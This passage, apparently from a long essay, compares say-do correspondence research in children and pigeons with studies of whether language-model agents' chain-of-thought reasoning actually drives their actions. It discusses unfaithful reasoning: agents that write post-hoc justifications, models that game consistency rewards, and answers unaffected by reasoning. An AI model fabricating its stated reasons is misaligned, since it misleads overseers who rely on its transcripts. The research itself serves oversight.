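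Small pieces of evidence add up if they are independent. A hundred agreements in a row, each with a ratio of about 1.02, give a combined ratio of about 7.7 (calculated from the unrounded figure). That would take the observer from 50 percent to 88 or 89 percent. But one disagreement cancels about 54 agreements, and even a faithful agent will probably slip at least once in a hundred steps. With 99 agreements and one disagreement, the combined ratio is only about 2.5.

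A hundred steps from one run are unlikely to be independent. They share a prompt, a task and a model, and a habit that makes words and actions match at one step will probably do the same at the next. In the extreme case, where a match at the first step guarantees a match at every later step, a hundred matches provide no more evidence than one.

A more serious limit arises if the rival account also predicts agreement 99 percent of the time. The ratio for each agreement is then exactly 1, so no number of agreements would change the odds. Disagreements would be uninformative too, since both accounts would predict them equally often. A rival could plausibly do this well, because an agent that invents its explanations has no obvious reason to act against the decision it has just announced, especially after training like that of Hu and colleagues' phone agent.

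In practice, an observer won't know which version of the rival to believe. Suppose the observer assigns a probability of 50 percent to faithful reasoning, 25 percent to the rival that predicts 97 percent agreement, and 25 percent to a rival that predicts 99 percent agreement, as faithful reasoning does. A hundred independent agreements raise the probability of faithful reasoning to about 64 percent. Further agreements can never raise it above two thirds, because they can nearly rule out the 97 percent rival but can't distinguish faithful reasoning from the 99 percent rival. This seems to me the better model of reading a great many consistent transcripts, in which the reader's confidence should rise for a while and then level off.

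### Innocent disagreements

The drop to 25 percent after one disagreement depends on the assumption that a faithful agent's actions rarely differ from its stated intentions. Several ordinary events can make them differ, and the more common these events are, the weaker a disagreement is as evidence of unfaithful reasoning.

The simplest reason for a mismatch is a change of mind. *Efeitos de Reforços Alternativos sobre a Correspondência Dizer-Fazer em Situações de Autocontrole* (Lima, 2009) gives the example of someone who promises to buy a particular book, then finds a better one in the shop and buys that instead. In Lima's experiment, ten university students declared which of two options they would choose over the next ten choices. Some conditions added a surprise card that could earn them fewer points than keeping their word, the same number, or more. Students kept their word less often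 when the card could earn them at least as many points. The new offer easily explains why they departed from what they had said, so the mismatch gives little reason to doubt that they meant it at the time.

An agent is in a similar position whenever it receives new results between its statement and its action. For example, it may write that it will run the tests, but then open the project folder, find no tests, and finish without running any. If it then writes that it found no tests, whether its words and actions are judged to agree depends on which statement the checker uses, as with the file permissions in Shayegani and colleagues' example.

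The right command can also fail, for example because the test program isn't installed on the machine. A checker who looks at the commands will conclude that the agent did what it said, but one who looks only for test results will conclude that it didn't.

Finally, the checker may misread the statement, as Wang's phrase parser often did. Suppose a checker gives the wrong verdict on 10 percent of steps, in either direction. With the earlier values, it would flag a mismatch on 10.8 percent of steps for the faithful agent and 12.4 percent for the rival, and most of those flags would be false. One flag would lower the probability of faithful reasoning from 50 to about 47 percent, whereas a true mismatch would lower it to 25 percent. With a checker this unreliable, reading the flagged transcripts by hand is far more useful than collecting more flags.

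## How training produces agreement in children, pigeons and models

Words and actions can match because someone trained them to match. Since the late 1960s, behavior analysts have used correspondence training, in which an experimenter rewards a child when the child's words and actions agree. AI developers have begun to reward models in a similar way. Such a reward may change the actions to fit the words or the words to fit the actions, and experiments with children have shown both.

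Children's words and actions can agree without training. Before a play period, four-year-olds said which toy they would play with. When they could name any toy, they usually went on to play with it, presumably because they named toys they liked. When an experimenter made them choose from toys they rarely used, they mostly didn't play with the one they named.

### Snacks for true reports

Risley and Hart (1968), in *Developing Correspondence Between the Non-Verbal and Verbal Behavior of Preschool Children*, worked with two groups of six preschoolers. The children had free play each day and could earn a snack at the end of the day. At first, a child got the snack for saying they had used a particular play material, whether or not it was true. Later, a child got it only if they really had used the material that day.

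Rewarding the words alone had little or no effect on play. When the researchers began to require true reports, all six children in one group started using the material. The children in the other group played much as before but claimed less often to have used it, until their reports matched their occasional use.

Both changes bring words and actions into agreement, so an observer who recorded only the rate of agreement could not tell them apart. Children might report less because false reports no longer earned them anything. Risley and Hart concluded from later work with these children that play changes to fit the words only if the children keep reporting at a high rate. A child who has stopped making false claims already has perfect agreement, and the missed snack is that child's only reason to play differently.

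With the children whose play had changed, the researchers alternated the two rules over a series of materials. Eventually the children used a material more even when the researchers rewarded only their words. Risley and Hart describe this as the children's words controlling what they did 22 or more hours later, because the children reported at the end of one day and played on the next. But the children also learned from the snack which material counted. A child who had learned that only true reports earn a snack might therefore use that material the next day, whatever they remembered saying. The snack would then cause both the report and the play.

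Rewards can also destroy existing agreement between what children say and what they do. Perez notes that this agreement usually disappears when experimenters reward any report, true or not. In one experiment, eight children aged three to five could play with at most three of six toys and then had to say which ones they had played with. Their reports were almost perfectly accurate until an experimenter began giving them a token for every toy they claimed. Two children then claimed all six toys, and five did so when the experimenter questioned them in a group, where they could see what the others earned. Their reports became accurate again once the tokens depended on accuracy.

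### Saying first or doing first

Stating an intention might help produce the action, which reporting it afterward cannot do. *Developing Correspondence between Children's Words and Deeds* (Israel and O'Leary, 1973) compared the two orders. Some preschoolers said what they would play with and then played, while others played first and then said what they had done. Rewarding the words alone was again not enough to produce agreement. When the reward depended on both the words and the play, agreement rose more in the children who spoke first. Reporting afterward led to high agreement only in children who had already been trained to speak first.

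Israel and O'Leary explained this as verbal self-control. They drew on the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who thought that speech begins to regulate behavior between about ages three and five. A child of that age who states a plan should therefore find it easier to carry out. If this explanation is right, stating an intention contributes to the action.

Perez describes a simpler explanation by Paniagua and Baer, that the advantage of speaking first may come from the timing of the rewards. The children who spoke first received rewards at two points in the sequence, and the children who reported afterward received them at only one. In Paniagua and Baer's own experiments, agreement was highest when the experimenter showed the child the prize right after the promise, or gave tokens for steps toward keeping the promise, such as taking the elevator to the playroom. Comparing the two orders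 can't settle whether timing explains the advantage, because the child makes a statement in both. Other experimenters took a more direct approach and left out the child's statement.

### Carrying the habit to new tasks

Luciano and Herruzo tested whether children who have learned to keep their word about one activity also keep it about others. The preschoolers in their experiment announced which of three figures they would touch.

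The researchers first checked that the children understood what it means to do what one says. An adult announced "I am going to close my eyes" and then either did so or touched their nose, and the child had to say whether the adult had done what they said. Twenty children judged five such cases correctly. The researchers then excluded those who already kept their own word in the tasks. The remaining eleven understood the idea but didn't act on it, even when they got tokens for announcing what they would do. The researchers had not yet rewarded them for keeping their word, so they may have been able to do it but seen no reason to.

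The training task was well chosen because a habit of always touching the top figure would not have produced steady agreement. The three figures were identical, so a child had little reason to prefer one, and the experimenter asked for a different answer if a child named the same position more than twice in a row. After each match, the child received a token and had to explain why, for example "because I did what I said I would do". The children needed between 14 and 51 trials to reach the standard of 11 matches in a row. The two youngest reached it only after the experimenter began taking away all their tokens for a mismatch.

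Five children kept stating their choice aloud. The other six gradually switched to stating it symbolically, by putting a sticker on a sheet of paper to show which figure they would touch. All eleven then tried three new tasks. The last column below gives the rate that random choices would produce.

| New task | Matched on first try, spoken | Matched on first try, symbolic | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
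| Put a pencil on one of three shelves | 1 of 5 | 5 of 6 | 1 in 3 |
| Pick up one of three objects | 2 of 5 | 5 of 6 | 1 in 3 |
| Go to one of two doors | 1 of 5 | 4 of 6 | 1 in 2 |

The first try matters most because the children received a reward for matching on it, and that reward could have taught them to match on later tries. The children who spoke matched on 4 of 15 first tries, compared with about 6 expected by chance, so there is no sign that they carried the habit over. The children who used stickers and cards matched on 14 of 18, twice the 7 expected by chance. Both groups learned quickly after the first try, and no child made more than two further errors.

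Luciano and Herruzo suggest that the symbols worked better because they brought a record of the statement to the place of action. Most of the children put the card for the chosen object or door in their pocket, although those who did were no more likely to succeed. The children with symbols also made their statement close to where they would act, while the others spoke in a separate room, so the shorter delay may have helped as much as the card did. Either way, an AI agent is usually in the easier position, because its stated decision remains in its input when it produces the action.

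Training can also teach children to consistently do something other than what they said. DiCola and Clayton (2017), in *Using Arbitrary Stimuli to Teach Say-Do Correspondence to Children with Autism*, showed children a card with a shape on it before they went to play. With some shapes, the child earned a treat for playing with the toy they had named, and with others, for playing with something else. The results were mixed, and two of the five children never reached the play stage because they didn't learn which shapes belonged together. But in an earlier experiment by Hernández López and colleagues, which DiCola and Clayton summarize, children learned to match or mismatch on cue and did so even for untrained behaviors. A say-do check that ignored the cues would have made these children look unreliable, although they were following the cues.

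### Pigeons

Say-do agreement does not require language. In *Correspondence as conditional stimulus control*, Lattal and Doepke (2001) built a version of the task for pigeons. Each trial began with two keys lit in different colors, and the bird chose one by pecking it. After a second of darkness, two keys lit up again, one in the color the bird had chosen and one in another color. The bird got food if it pecked the color it had chosen, and the chamber went dark if it pecked the other. The researchers treated the first peck as "saying" and the second as "doing".

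For a long time, three pigeons matched on only half of the trials, which is chance with two keys. Changing the pause between trials or the number of pecks required for a choice made no difference. The researchers then added a correction procedure. After a mismatch, they offered the bird only the color it had chosen in the "saying" part, and repeated this until it matched. Two of the three then learned to match reliably. Three other pigeons, which had the correction procedure from the start, learned quickly.

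In Lattal and Doepke's experiment, the pigeons' second peck seems to have depended on the first, or on the bird's memory of it. When the researchers gave food for either choice in the second part, matching fell back to chance, and it returned when food again depended on a match. Longer delays between the two parts also reduced matching. These results make it unlikely that the birds simply pecked a favorite color twice. The pigeons' "saying" both matched and influenced their "doing", although they gave no reason for their choice.

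In *Why Pigeons Say What They Do*, da Silva and Lattal (2010) trained pigeons to choose red, green or white and then match that choice. They varied how long a bird could eat after matching on each color and how many pecks it had to make to choose that color. The birds' first choices shifted with the reward and effort, but their matching accuracy stayed the same. Nobody could have worked out why a bird chose red from its accuracy alone. An agent's say-do agreement could likewise stay at 99 percent while a promised bonus that it never mentions changes which decision it announces.

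Children and language models may well reach agreement in a different way from pigeons. Perez writes that Lattal and Doepke don't claim a point-by-point analogy with people. But the pigeons show that high agreement is possible without any stated reason.

### Rewarding models for consistency

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, the reasoning can gradually stop matching that answer.

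In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) observed this drift in a model that answers questions about pictures. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer in the required format and 0.1 for the format alone. As training went on, its answers became more accurate but generally less consistent with the conclusions of its reasoning. The researchers call this a loss of faithfulness, but they state that they mean only agreement between reasoning and answer.

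They also tested published models by starting the reasoning for them with a false claim about the picture. Some models went on to argue for the wrong option but then gave the correct one. This mismatch suggests that the answer came from the picture and not from the written argument.

Zhao and colleagues then changed the reward so that the model got credit only if its answer was correct and matched its reasoning. This helped keep answers and reasoning consistent, but it worked badly with another part of the training. To teach the model to check text against the picture, they had added a caption or an opening line of reasoning to about 40 percent of the questions, and made these true or false equally often. Under the new reward, the model fell back on following the true ones, which brought full credit, and did not learn to distinguish them from the false ones. Results also varied considerably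 between training runs that differed only in their random starting values, so the size of any effect in these experiments is uncertain.

*Position* makes a broader case for this kind of training. Ordinary training scores each response separately, but some faults appear only when one compares responses. For example, a model may give different answers to the same question depending on which answer the user seems to prefer, and each answer may look reasonable alone. The paper proposes adding a term for consistency to the usual training objective:

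*total objective* = *usual objective* + λ × *average consistency*

Consistency is 0 when a set of responses fits together and −1 when it doesn't, and λ sets its weight in the objective. The usual objective has to remain because a model trained for consistency alone could avoid contradicting itself by giving the same reply to every question.

Trainers can often score consistency without knowing the correct answer, which is attractive when developers have already used most of the available text. *Position* also distinguishes training a model's descriptions to fit its behavior from training its behavior to fit its descriptions. Risley and Hart saw both changes in their preschoolers, but here the trainer chooses which one to aim for. The paper predicts that each will help the other, since a model that can describe its own faults could use the descriptions to correct them. That is a reasonable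 hope, but the paper also cites work in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with users.

### Better reasoning or better-fitting text

If a model's reasoning is sound, rewarding it for matching its actions to its stated reasons can make it act on those reasons, as the designers intend. But the model can earn the same reward by choosing an action first and then writing reasons that fit it.

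Hu and colleagues' reward for phone agents combines a correct action with a match between thought and action. Suppose, as an invented example, that the two parts count equally and that two agents always choose the correct action. The first reasons its way to the action, but in 2 percent of steps its stated reasoning contradicts the action. The second picks the action straight from the prompt and then writes a reason that always fits. The first would average a reward of 0.99 and the second a reward of 1, so the agent that makes up its reasons would score slightly higher.

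An agent could also improve its score by stating vaguer intentions, much as some of Risley and Hart's children reported less. For example, "I will look into the build" fits almost any next command. To change the agent's actions, a trainer would have to keep its stated intentions specific, just as those children had to keep reporting.

Risley and Hart could find out whether a child had really used the material, so they could reward true reports. Someone who trains a model this way has no record of what led the agent to its choice, so they can base the reward only on how the stated reason compares with visible things, such as the action. Zhao and colleagues similarly warn that a model can reshape its reasoning to earn reward while its actual decisions remain only weakly connected to that reasoning.

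Running the model on the same tasks before and after training can show whether its actions changed or the reasons it writes for them. If it takes the same actions but writes different reasons, the training has mainly changed the text. The new reasons could still be truer than the old ones, so this comparison narrows down the possibilities but doesn't establish whether the reasoning is faithful.

Zhao and colleagues tested five published models on five sets of questions about pictures, with and without written reasoning. Without it, accuracy never fell by more than 2.25 percentage points, and it rose in 12 of the 25 comparisons. The models could evidently answer most of these questions just as well without writing anything first, so the reasons they write may play no part in the answer. However, equal accuracy doesn't mean that the answers were the same on every question, and reasoning may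 matter more on harder tasks.

The false openings provide a more direct test. After a false opening, Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker gave the correct answer a probability close to zero, while SpaceR usually kept to the correct answer. All three models came from the same original model through reinforcement learning, so the influence of written reasoning can differ widely even between closely related models. Running this test before and after consistency training would help show whether the training changes that influence. If agreement improves but false openings change the answer no more often than before, the model has probably learned to fit its text to its answers. If they change the answer more often, the written reasoning has gained influence, although the model has also become easier to mislead.

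Trainers could also reward a stronger kind of consistency that covers several prompts. An example in *Position* is a model that says it would refuse one request but not another, which a trainer can check by making both requests. The agent with the outdated date library might write that it would leave the library alone if the log showed a current version. The trainer could then change the log and run the agent again. If the agent updated the library anyway, it would lose the reward, even though its words and actions had matched the first time. A reason made up to fit one action would have a harder time passing this test, because it would also have to predict what the agent does when the facts change. But the trainer has to think of the right fact to change. The agent might update the library only when the log shows an old version and it has been told to keep everything current. Changing only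 the log would not reveal that the instruction mattered.

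## Experiments that removed the spoken intention

In correspondence training, the reward comes after the action, so it rewards the action itself as well as the match with what the child said. If a child says "blocks" every morning and gets a snack for then playing with blocks, the snack might increase block play just as much if the child had said nothing. Rogers-Warren and Baer raised this possibility in 1976. Leaving out the statement and keeping the rest of the procedure would test it.

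### Rewarding the action alone

Deacon and Konarski (1987), in *Correspondence training*, tested the idea with twelve adults with intellectual disabilities. The tasks were manual actions that produced something to hear or see. Six people received say-do training, and the other six received a reward for doing the action, with no training in saying what they would do.

The researchers saw no apparent difference between the two groups during training. In each group, correspondence also seemed to generalize beyond the trained actions for four of the six people. This is surprising in the group whose reward never depended on keeping their word. If correspondence generalized without that reward, the same result in the other group is poor evidence that say-do training taught people to direct their actions with their words.

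With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. If say-do training gave the general skill to 80 percent of people and rewarding the action alone gave it to 50 percent, then in groups of six, the action-only group would still do at least as well about one time in five. Four people apparently learned the skill without training in saying, so the experiment is decent evidence that people can do so, but much weaker evidence that such training makes no difference.

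Deacon and Konarski concluded that correspondence training doesn't necessarily lead people to regulate their behavior with their own statements. They thought *rule-governed behavior* explained the results better. Behavior is rule-governed when it is controlled by a verbal description of what to do and, usually, of what will follow. Behavior analysts contrast this with contingency-shaped behavior, which comes from direct experience of the consequences. A driver who slows down because a sign warns of a speed camera is following a rule, whereas one who slows down there after several fines has learned from the consequences.

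Behavior that follows a rule can look identical to behavior that doesn't until conditions change. *Human Schedule Performance, Protocol Analysis, and the "Silent Dog" Methodology* (Cabello, Luciano and colleagues, 2004) describes an earlier experiment in which people earned points under changing requirements. Those who had formulated or received a rule initially coped better with complex requirements. But they adapted less well when the requirements changed, presumably because they kept following a rule that no longer applied.

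A stated intention, such as "I will press the red button," is different from a rule, such as "I get a reward if I do what the trainer wants." Someone who follows that rule will press the button with or without an announcement, and will also make the announcement if the trainer wants one. The rule would then cause both the words and the action. This explanation fits what Deacon and Konarski found, but they inferred the rule from the results. Comparing the two groups could not show whether anyone was following a rule, or which one.

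### Leaving out the child's statement

Israel and Brown (1977) found in *Correspondence training, prior verbal training, and control of nonverbal behavior* that preliminary verbal training made essentially no difference to the results. Baer, Detrich and Weninger (1988), in *On the Functional Role of the Verbalization in Correspondence Training Procedures*, went further and removed the child's statement from the training itself.

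The researchers studied six children playing with toys at a day-care center. Rewarding only the children's statements had little or no effect on their play, as Risley and Hart had found twenty years earlier. In the first experiment, an adult gave a prompt before play and a reward after it, and the researchers varied only whether the child made a statement in between. The children played with the target toy about as much with the statement as without it, so ΔP was about zero when the researchers compared the two conditions in a contingency space.

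In the second experiment, the researchers added a condition in which neither the adult nor the child said anything before play:

| Adult's prompt | Child's statement | Play with the target toy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Higher |
| Yes | No | No clear difference |
| No | No | Much lower |

The simplest interpretation is that the prompt led the child to name the toy and, separately, to play with it. Someone who watched only ordinary training sessions would have seen a child name a toy and then play with it, and might well have concluded that the child was carrying out a plan. The invented example of the coding agent whose instructions asked for tests has the same causal structure. Baer and colleagues had a stronger method than sorting old records, because they decided when a child would speak and so did not have to worry that the children spoke only on days when they already wanted the toy.

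The same three rows could also occur if either the prompt or the child's own statement is enough to send the child to the toy. Removing the statement would then change nothing as long as the prompt remained, while removing both would lower play sharply, as it did. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need children who name a toy without any prompt from an adult. That is hard to arrange, but it matters most for self-control, since a child who can direct their own behavior should be able to do so when no adult is asking.

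The children may also have answered the prompt silently. A child who doesn't say "I'll play with the blocks" can still think it, and the thought might have the same effect. Baer and colleagues concluded only that their results cast doubt on correspondence training as a way to promote self-regulation, which seems about right. For these children, saying the words aloud added nothing noticeable to the prompt and the reward.

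### When speaking seems to help

Some experiments from the same period suggest the opposite. Ward and Stare (1990), in *The Role of Subject Verbalization in Generalized Correspondence*, divided twelve kindergarten children between two kinds of training. In one, the children stated the intention themselves, while in the other, the experimenter chose and named the behavior and rewarded the child for performing it. The children who stated the intention themselves generalized more, and Ward and Stare suggested that a child may have to make the statement to learn correspondence as a general skill.

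This result doesn't directly contradict Baer and colleagues, who measured play with the toys used in training. A statement might add nothing to the trained activity and still help a child carry the habit to a new one. It might also help simply because the children in correspondence training had practiced doing what they said, which is what a test of generalized correspondence measures. The result does conflict with Deacon and Konarski's, since the same number of people in each of their groups seemed to generalize. The experiments differed in age group and tasks, and both were so small that chance could explain the disagreement.

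Self-instruction training, which teaches children to talk themselves through a task, provides better evidence that talk can affect behavior. Osnes and colleagues (1988), in *The functional role of preschoolers' verbalizations in the generalization of self-instructional training*, taught preschoolers this method and then observed them in the classroom. The children improved in the training setting, but their classroom work improved only once they were giving themselves instructions aloud there too. They then answered more accurately, stayed on task better and finished their work more efficiently.

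The researchers staggered the start of training across children, which makes coincidence less likely. If each child improves only after their own training begins, a general change in the classroom is a poor explanation. Still, the experimenter did not randomly choose when the children spoke. A child's decision to concentrate may cause both the talking and the better work.

The content of the talk may also explain why self-instruction helped when naming a toy did not. Instructions for a piece of schoolwork can remind a child of a step they would otherwise forget, but "I will play with the blocks" doesn't include anything about how to play with them. Similarly, an agent that writes "I will run the tests" is doing little more than announcing its next action, while a list of the six files that still need changes could help the agent avoid missing one.

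Stating a useful intention isn't always enough to guide action, though. *A Use of Self-Instruction to Extend the Generalization* describes three preschoolers who couldn't find what two pictures had in common and then sort a deck of cards by that feature. An experimenter taught them to name the common features and to answer the question "What are you looking for?" before they sorted. The children could then say what they were looking for, such as blue triangles, but they still sorted inaccurately. They sorted without mistakes only after the experimenter taught them to connect the sorting to their answer.

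The children said the same kind of sentence before sorting in both stages, but it seems to have guided their sorting only in the later one. An observer would have noticed the change because the children had been getting the cards wrong. If they had already been sorting correctly by some other method, their words and actions would have agreed before and after the extra teaching, and an observer could not have told when the words began to guide the sorting.

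Researchers did not settle when a person's own statement helps. *A review of correspondence training* (Lloyd, 2002) reports that work on correspondence nearly stopped after 1992.

### The silent dog method

An experimenter can remove a person's spoken statement but not their silent speech, so behavior analysts developed an indirect method. It starts from the think-aloud procedure that Ericsson and Simon (1980) discussed in *Verbal Reports as Data*. A person says everything that comes to mind while working on a task, without planning or explaining it, as if alone in the room. The experimenter may first have them practice on a sum such as 127 plus 35.

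A recording of this talk can show that people who say certain things also perform better. But the talk may have improved the performance, the performance may have prompted the talk, or something else may have caused both. Hayes (1986), in *The Case of the Silent Dog*, proposed additional controls to deal with this. The name comes from a Sherlock Holmes story in which a guard dog fails to bark during a crime, which tells Holmes that the dog knew the culprit. Here, too, the informative event is something that doesn't happen, because the method begins by looking for an absence of change. It makes three predictions:

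1. People perform the same whether they think aloud or work silently.
2. Their performance changes when something disrupts their self-talk.
3. Their recorded words, given to other people, change those people's performance in a consistent way that fits what the words say.

Suppose someone has to wait three seconds between key presses and counts "one, two, three". Counting aloud should make no difference if this person was already counting silently. But the same would be true if the counting had no effect on their timing, so unchanged performance proves little by itself. The method therefore also disrupts the counting. Reciting the alphabet should make people press at the wrong times if they rely on counting, but not if they don't. Finally, the experimenter passes the counting strategy to newcomers. If they start to wait the right length of time, the words contain something useful for this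 task.

Each of these tests can go wrong. Thinking aloud usually has little effect on how people think, according to evidence cited in *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs*, so many tasks will easily pass the comparison with silence. But Cabello Luque and O'Hora's review, *Verbal Reports in the Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (2016), includes an experiment in which giving verbal reports generally improved performance. Speaking affected how people did that task, so their reports can't simply stand in for what people do in silence.

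Disrupting self-talk is harder to get right. Cabello and O'Hora (2002), in *Addressing the Limitations of Protocol Analysis*, point out that the distracting activity must interfere with speech without making the task impossible. If the task is to press a key, a person can do it while reciting letters but not while writing on paper. Even reciting letters takes attention, though, and that alone may make a person do worse. A fairer comparison would include an equally demanding distraction that uses no words, such as tracking a moving dot. If both distractions impaired performance equally, the loss of self-talk would not be the likely cause.

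Giving a speaker's words to other people lets the experimenter control them, which provides much better evidence than a correlation. But this shows how the words affect a listener, not whether they guided the speaker. An experienced cook who judges by smell when bread is done can still correctly tell a beginner to bake it for forty minutes. The advice will improve the beginner's bread even though the cook doesn't bake by time.

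### A game with two hidden requirements

Cabello and colleagues applied part of the method to twelve students who played a simple computer game. Each student moved a black circle across a grid of 36 squares to reach a symbol. To make a move, they had to press the space bar in the right way and then press an arrow key. Sometimes the game required exactly eight presses of the space bar, and sometimes a single press after a wait of at least three seconds. The screen didn't show which requirement applied, so the students had to work it out from whether the circle moved.

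There were four groups of three students. Two groups thought aloud and two worked silently. Within each pair, one group also had to carry out short spoken activities during the game, such as counting backward, adding numbers or spelling a word in reverse. The researchers scored how well each student adjusted to the two requirements:

*adjustment index* = *pressing rate, eight presses* / (*pressing rate, eight presses* + *pressing rate, waiting*)

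A student who pressed equally fast under both requirements would score 0.5. One who pressed fast when the game required eight presses and slowly when it required a wait would score closer to 1. These are the twelve scores:

| | With distracting activities | Without distracting activities |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | 0.485, 0.692, 0.869 | 0.533, 0.808, 0.831 |
| Silent | 0.482, 0.580, 0.675 | 0.473, 0.802, 0.821 |

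In every group, two students learned both requirements and one learned only to press eight times. Cabello and colleagues saw no obvious difference between thinking aloud and silence, as the method predicts. The students who thought aloud averaged 0.70 and the silent ones 0.64, a gap of 0.06. The method does predict a difference for the distracting activities, and students averaged 0.63 with them and 0.71 without, a gap of 0.08. The two gaps are so similar in size that it's hard to count only the second as an effect.

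The better evidence of disruption comes from shorter stretches of the game. One student had learned both requirements and was steadily earning moves under the eight-press requirement, but stopped making correct moves whenever the activities appeared on the screen. Such effects faded, and by the end of the experiment the researchers could no longer see them. The 2016 review, which shares an author with the experiment, reports that the activities altered performance but doesn't mention that the effect wore off.

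The fading may be informative. Students tended to talk less, and in shorter phrases, as they went on. Perhaps they needed to count while they were learning the game and later pressed the right number of times out of habit. If so, the words mattered only early on, even if students still said them now and then. The students may also have just become better at doing two things at once. The choice of activities makes the results harder to interpret, since Cabello and O'Hora report from a study with the same list that some activities hardly disrupted anything and others were incompatible with the task.

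Cabello and colleagues then sorted what the six talking students had said. Students who counted more tended to adjust better (correlation 0.757), and students who spent more of their talk describing the game tended to adjust worse (correlation −0.866). With only six students, the correlation for counting is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level in a one-sided test, but not in the more common two-sided test. Counting made up 41 percent of the remarks of each of two students, but one learned both requirements and the other only one.

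The order of events is more persuasive. One student hardly counted in the first session and learned neither requirement. In the second session, the student began to count and soon mastered the eight presses. When the game switched to waiting, the student stopped counting and did badly, then started counting again and improved considerably. Cabello and colleagues argue that counting helped the student learn, because it came before the improvement. That is plausible, since counting is an obvious way to make exactly eight presses. But the student might already have realized that the number of presses mattered, and that realization could have led first to the counting and then to the better play.

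Cabello and colleagues did not take the natural next step of telling new players to count. Instead, they relied on older experiments in which people who were encouraged to count adapted well to tasks with timed rewards. Those experiments make it likely that counting can help, though they used different people and tasks.

### What passing all three tests establishes

The 2016 review lists six experiments that explicitly used the silent dog method, four of which applied all three controls. Those four covered shopping skills in children with developmental delays, sorting tasks involving smells, safe behavior in a simulated job, and computer tasks for children with autism, and all reported the predicted pattern. In the safety experiment, new participants behaved differently after receiving earlier participants' statements, and remarks about safety were associated with more safe behavior.

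Hayes, White and Bissett (1998), in *Protocol analysis and the "silent dog" method*, argue that the right pattern of results can show unambiguously that a person's behavior follows self-generated rules, and that researchers can sometimes learn from it, "in a functional sense", what the person was thinking. According to Cabello Luque and O'Hora, the aim is to show that the spoken words and the silent rule have the same function and depend on the same variables. The two don't need to have the same content, and the reviewers think nobody could prove that they do.

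Suppose a player says "wait three seconds" before each press, then silently hums a bar of music that lasts about that long. Saying the sentence aloud doesn't change the player's timing, but reciting the alphabet ruins it because the player can no longer hum. Other players told to wait three seconds do well. The player passes all three tests without ever mentioning the humming that set the timing. Claude 3.5 Haiku was unfaithful in much the same way when it gave the textbook method as its account of how it added 36 and 59.

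Small samples make the comparison with silence easier to pass, because the method counts finding no difference as a success. In the computer game, the twelve scores give a 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of thinking aloud from a drop of about 0.14 to a rise of about 0.27. An effect near either end would be large, given that all the scores lay between 0.47 and 0.87. Showing that thinking aloud changes almost nothing would take far more than twelve students. Small samples make the other two tests easier to fail, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect of disruption or of passing the words on. One of the four full applications had only two participants, and the reviewers complain that researchers used such different procedures that their results are hard to combine.

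The method also doesn't show why a speaker adopted the rule that guides the action. Suppose a child at the day-care center says "I'm going to the blocks because I like building", and the sentence passes all three tests. That would be good evidence that the child's words were guiding the play. But the child might still have chosen blocks because of the adult's prompt. To find out, a researcher would have to remove the prompt, as Baer and colleagues did.

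## Experiments that edit or replace a model's reasoning

An experimenter can change a language model's stated reasoning before the model acts. The reasoning is text in the model's input, so the experimenter can stop the model, rewrite the text, and let the model go on as if it had written the new version itself. Baer and colleagues could leave out a child's statement, but they could not change it once the child had made it.

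In the notation from the start, the model draws its action from P(*a* | *p*, *c*), where *p* is the prompt and *c* is the chain of thought. The experimenter keeps *p* fixed, replaces *c* with an altered text *c′*, and compares:

P(*a* | *p*, *c*) with P(*a* | *p*, *c′*)

If the two differ, the action depends causally on the text. A shared cause in the prompt can produce a high ΔP, but it can't produce this difference, because the prompt is the same in both cases.

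In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) used four versions of this test that later researchers have built on. They cut the reasoning short, added a mistake to it, reworded it, or replaced it with filler such as dots. If a model gives the same answer after all of these changes, its answer probably didn't depend on the reasoning.

After an edit, the experimenter can make the model act immediately or let it write more reasoning first. In the second case, the model could detect and undo the edit, which makes the result much harder to interpret.

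### Cutting the reasoning short

*Fast ECoT* (2025) applied the truncation test to a robot. After each reasoning step, the researchers forced the model to choose a movement and measured how far that movement was from its final one. The distance was already small before the first step, probably because the model was adapted from one that acted without reasoning.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tracked how an agent's choice of move changed as it reasoned. The agent, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze drawn in text. On each turn it saw the whole maze, reasoned, and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers cut the reasoning short at many points in 1,276 decisions and made the model choose a direction immediately. The move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 over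 the first tenth of the reasoning, not far above the 0.25 expected by chance, and 0.92 over the last quarter. The favored move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning.

The decision therefore seems to have formed during the reasoning, but before the model stated it. In 753 decisions, the researchers found a sentence that committed the model to a move. In all but one, the favored move had settled before that sentence, typically 523 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier. A sentence like "I should go right" came too late to produce the choice, although the text before it may well have helped produce it.

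Okcu and colleagues also inserted a sentence claiming that the model's second-favorite move was correct. The model switched to the suggested move every time when the move it would otherwise have made still had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 percent of cases when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the favored move less than 10 percent of the time.

These two results suggest that deleting a sentence and replacing it would lead to different conclusions about how much it influenced the model. Deleting the model's own announcement would probably change little, because the choice was already made, but replacing it with the opposite announcement would usually change the move. Replacement shows how strongly the model responds to the new words, and that effect can be much larger than the effect of the original words.

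### Reasoning from another situation

Okcu and colleagues also took reasoning that the model had written in one situation and placed it after the prompt for another, in which the model had chosen a different move. Across 396 cases, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move it had originally chosen after the transplanted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally chosen for the prompt. The results were similar whether the researchers transplanted the first 10, 50 or 90 percent of the reasoning.

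In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) ran a similar test on two small models with public weights, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each model acts as an agent that manages a few files. It has to move every unlocked log file to an archive and never touch a locked one. Sometimes the agent receives a message that a file's lock has switched, but not the new setting, so it has to work that out from the history.

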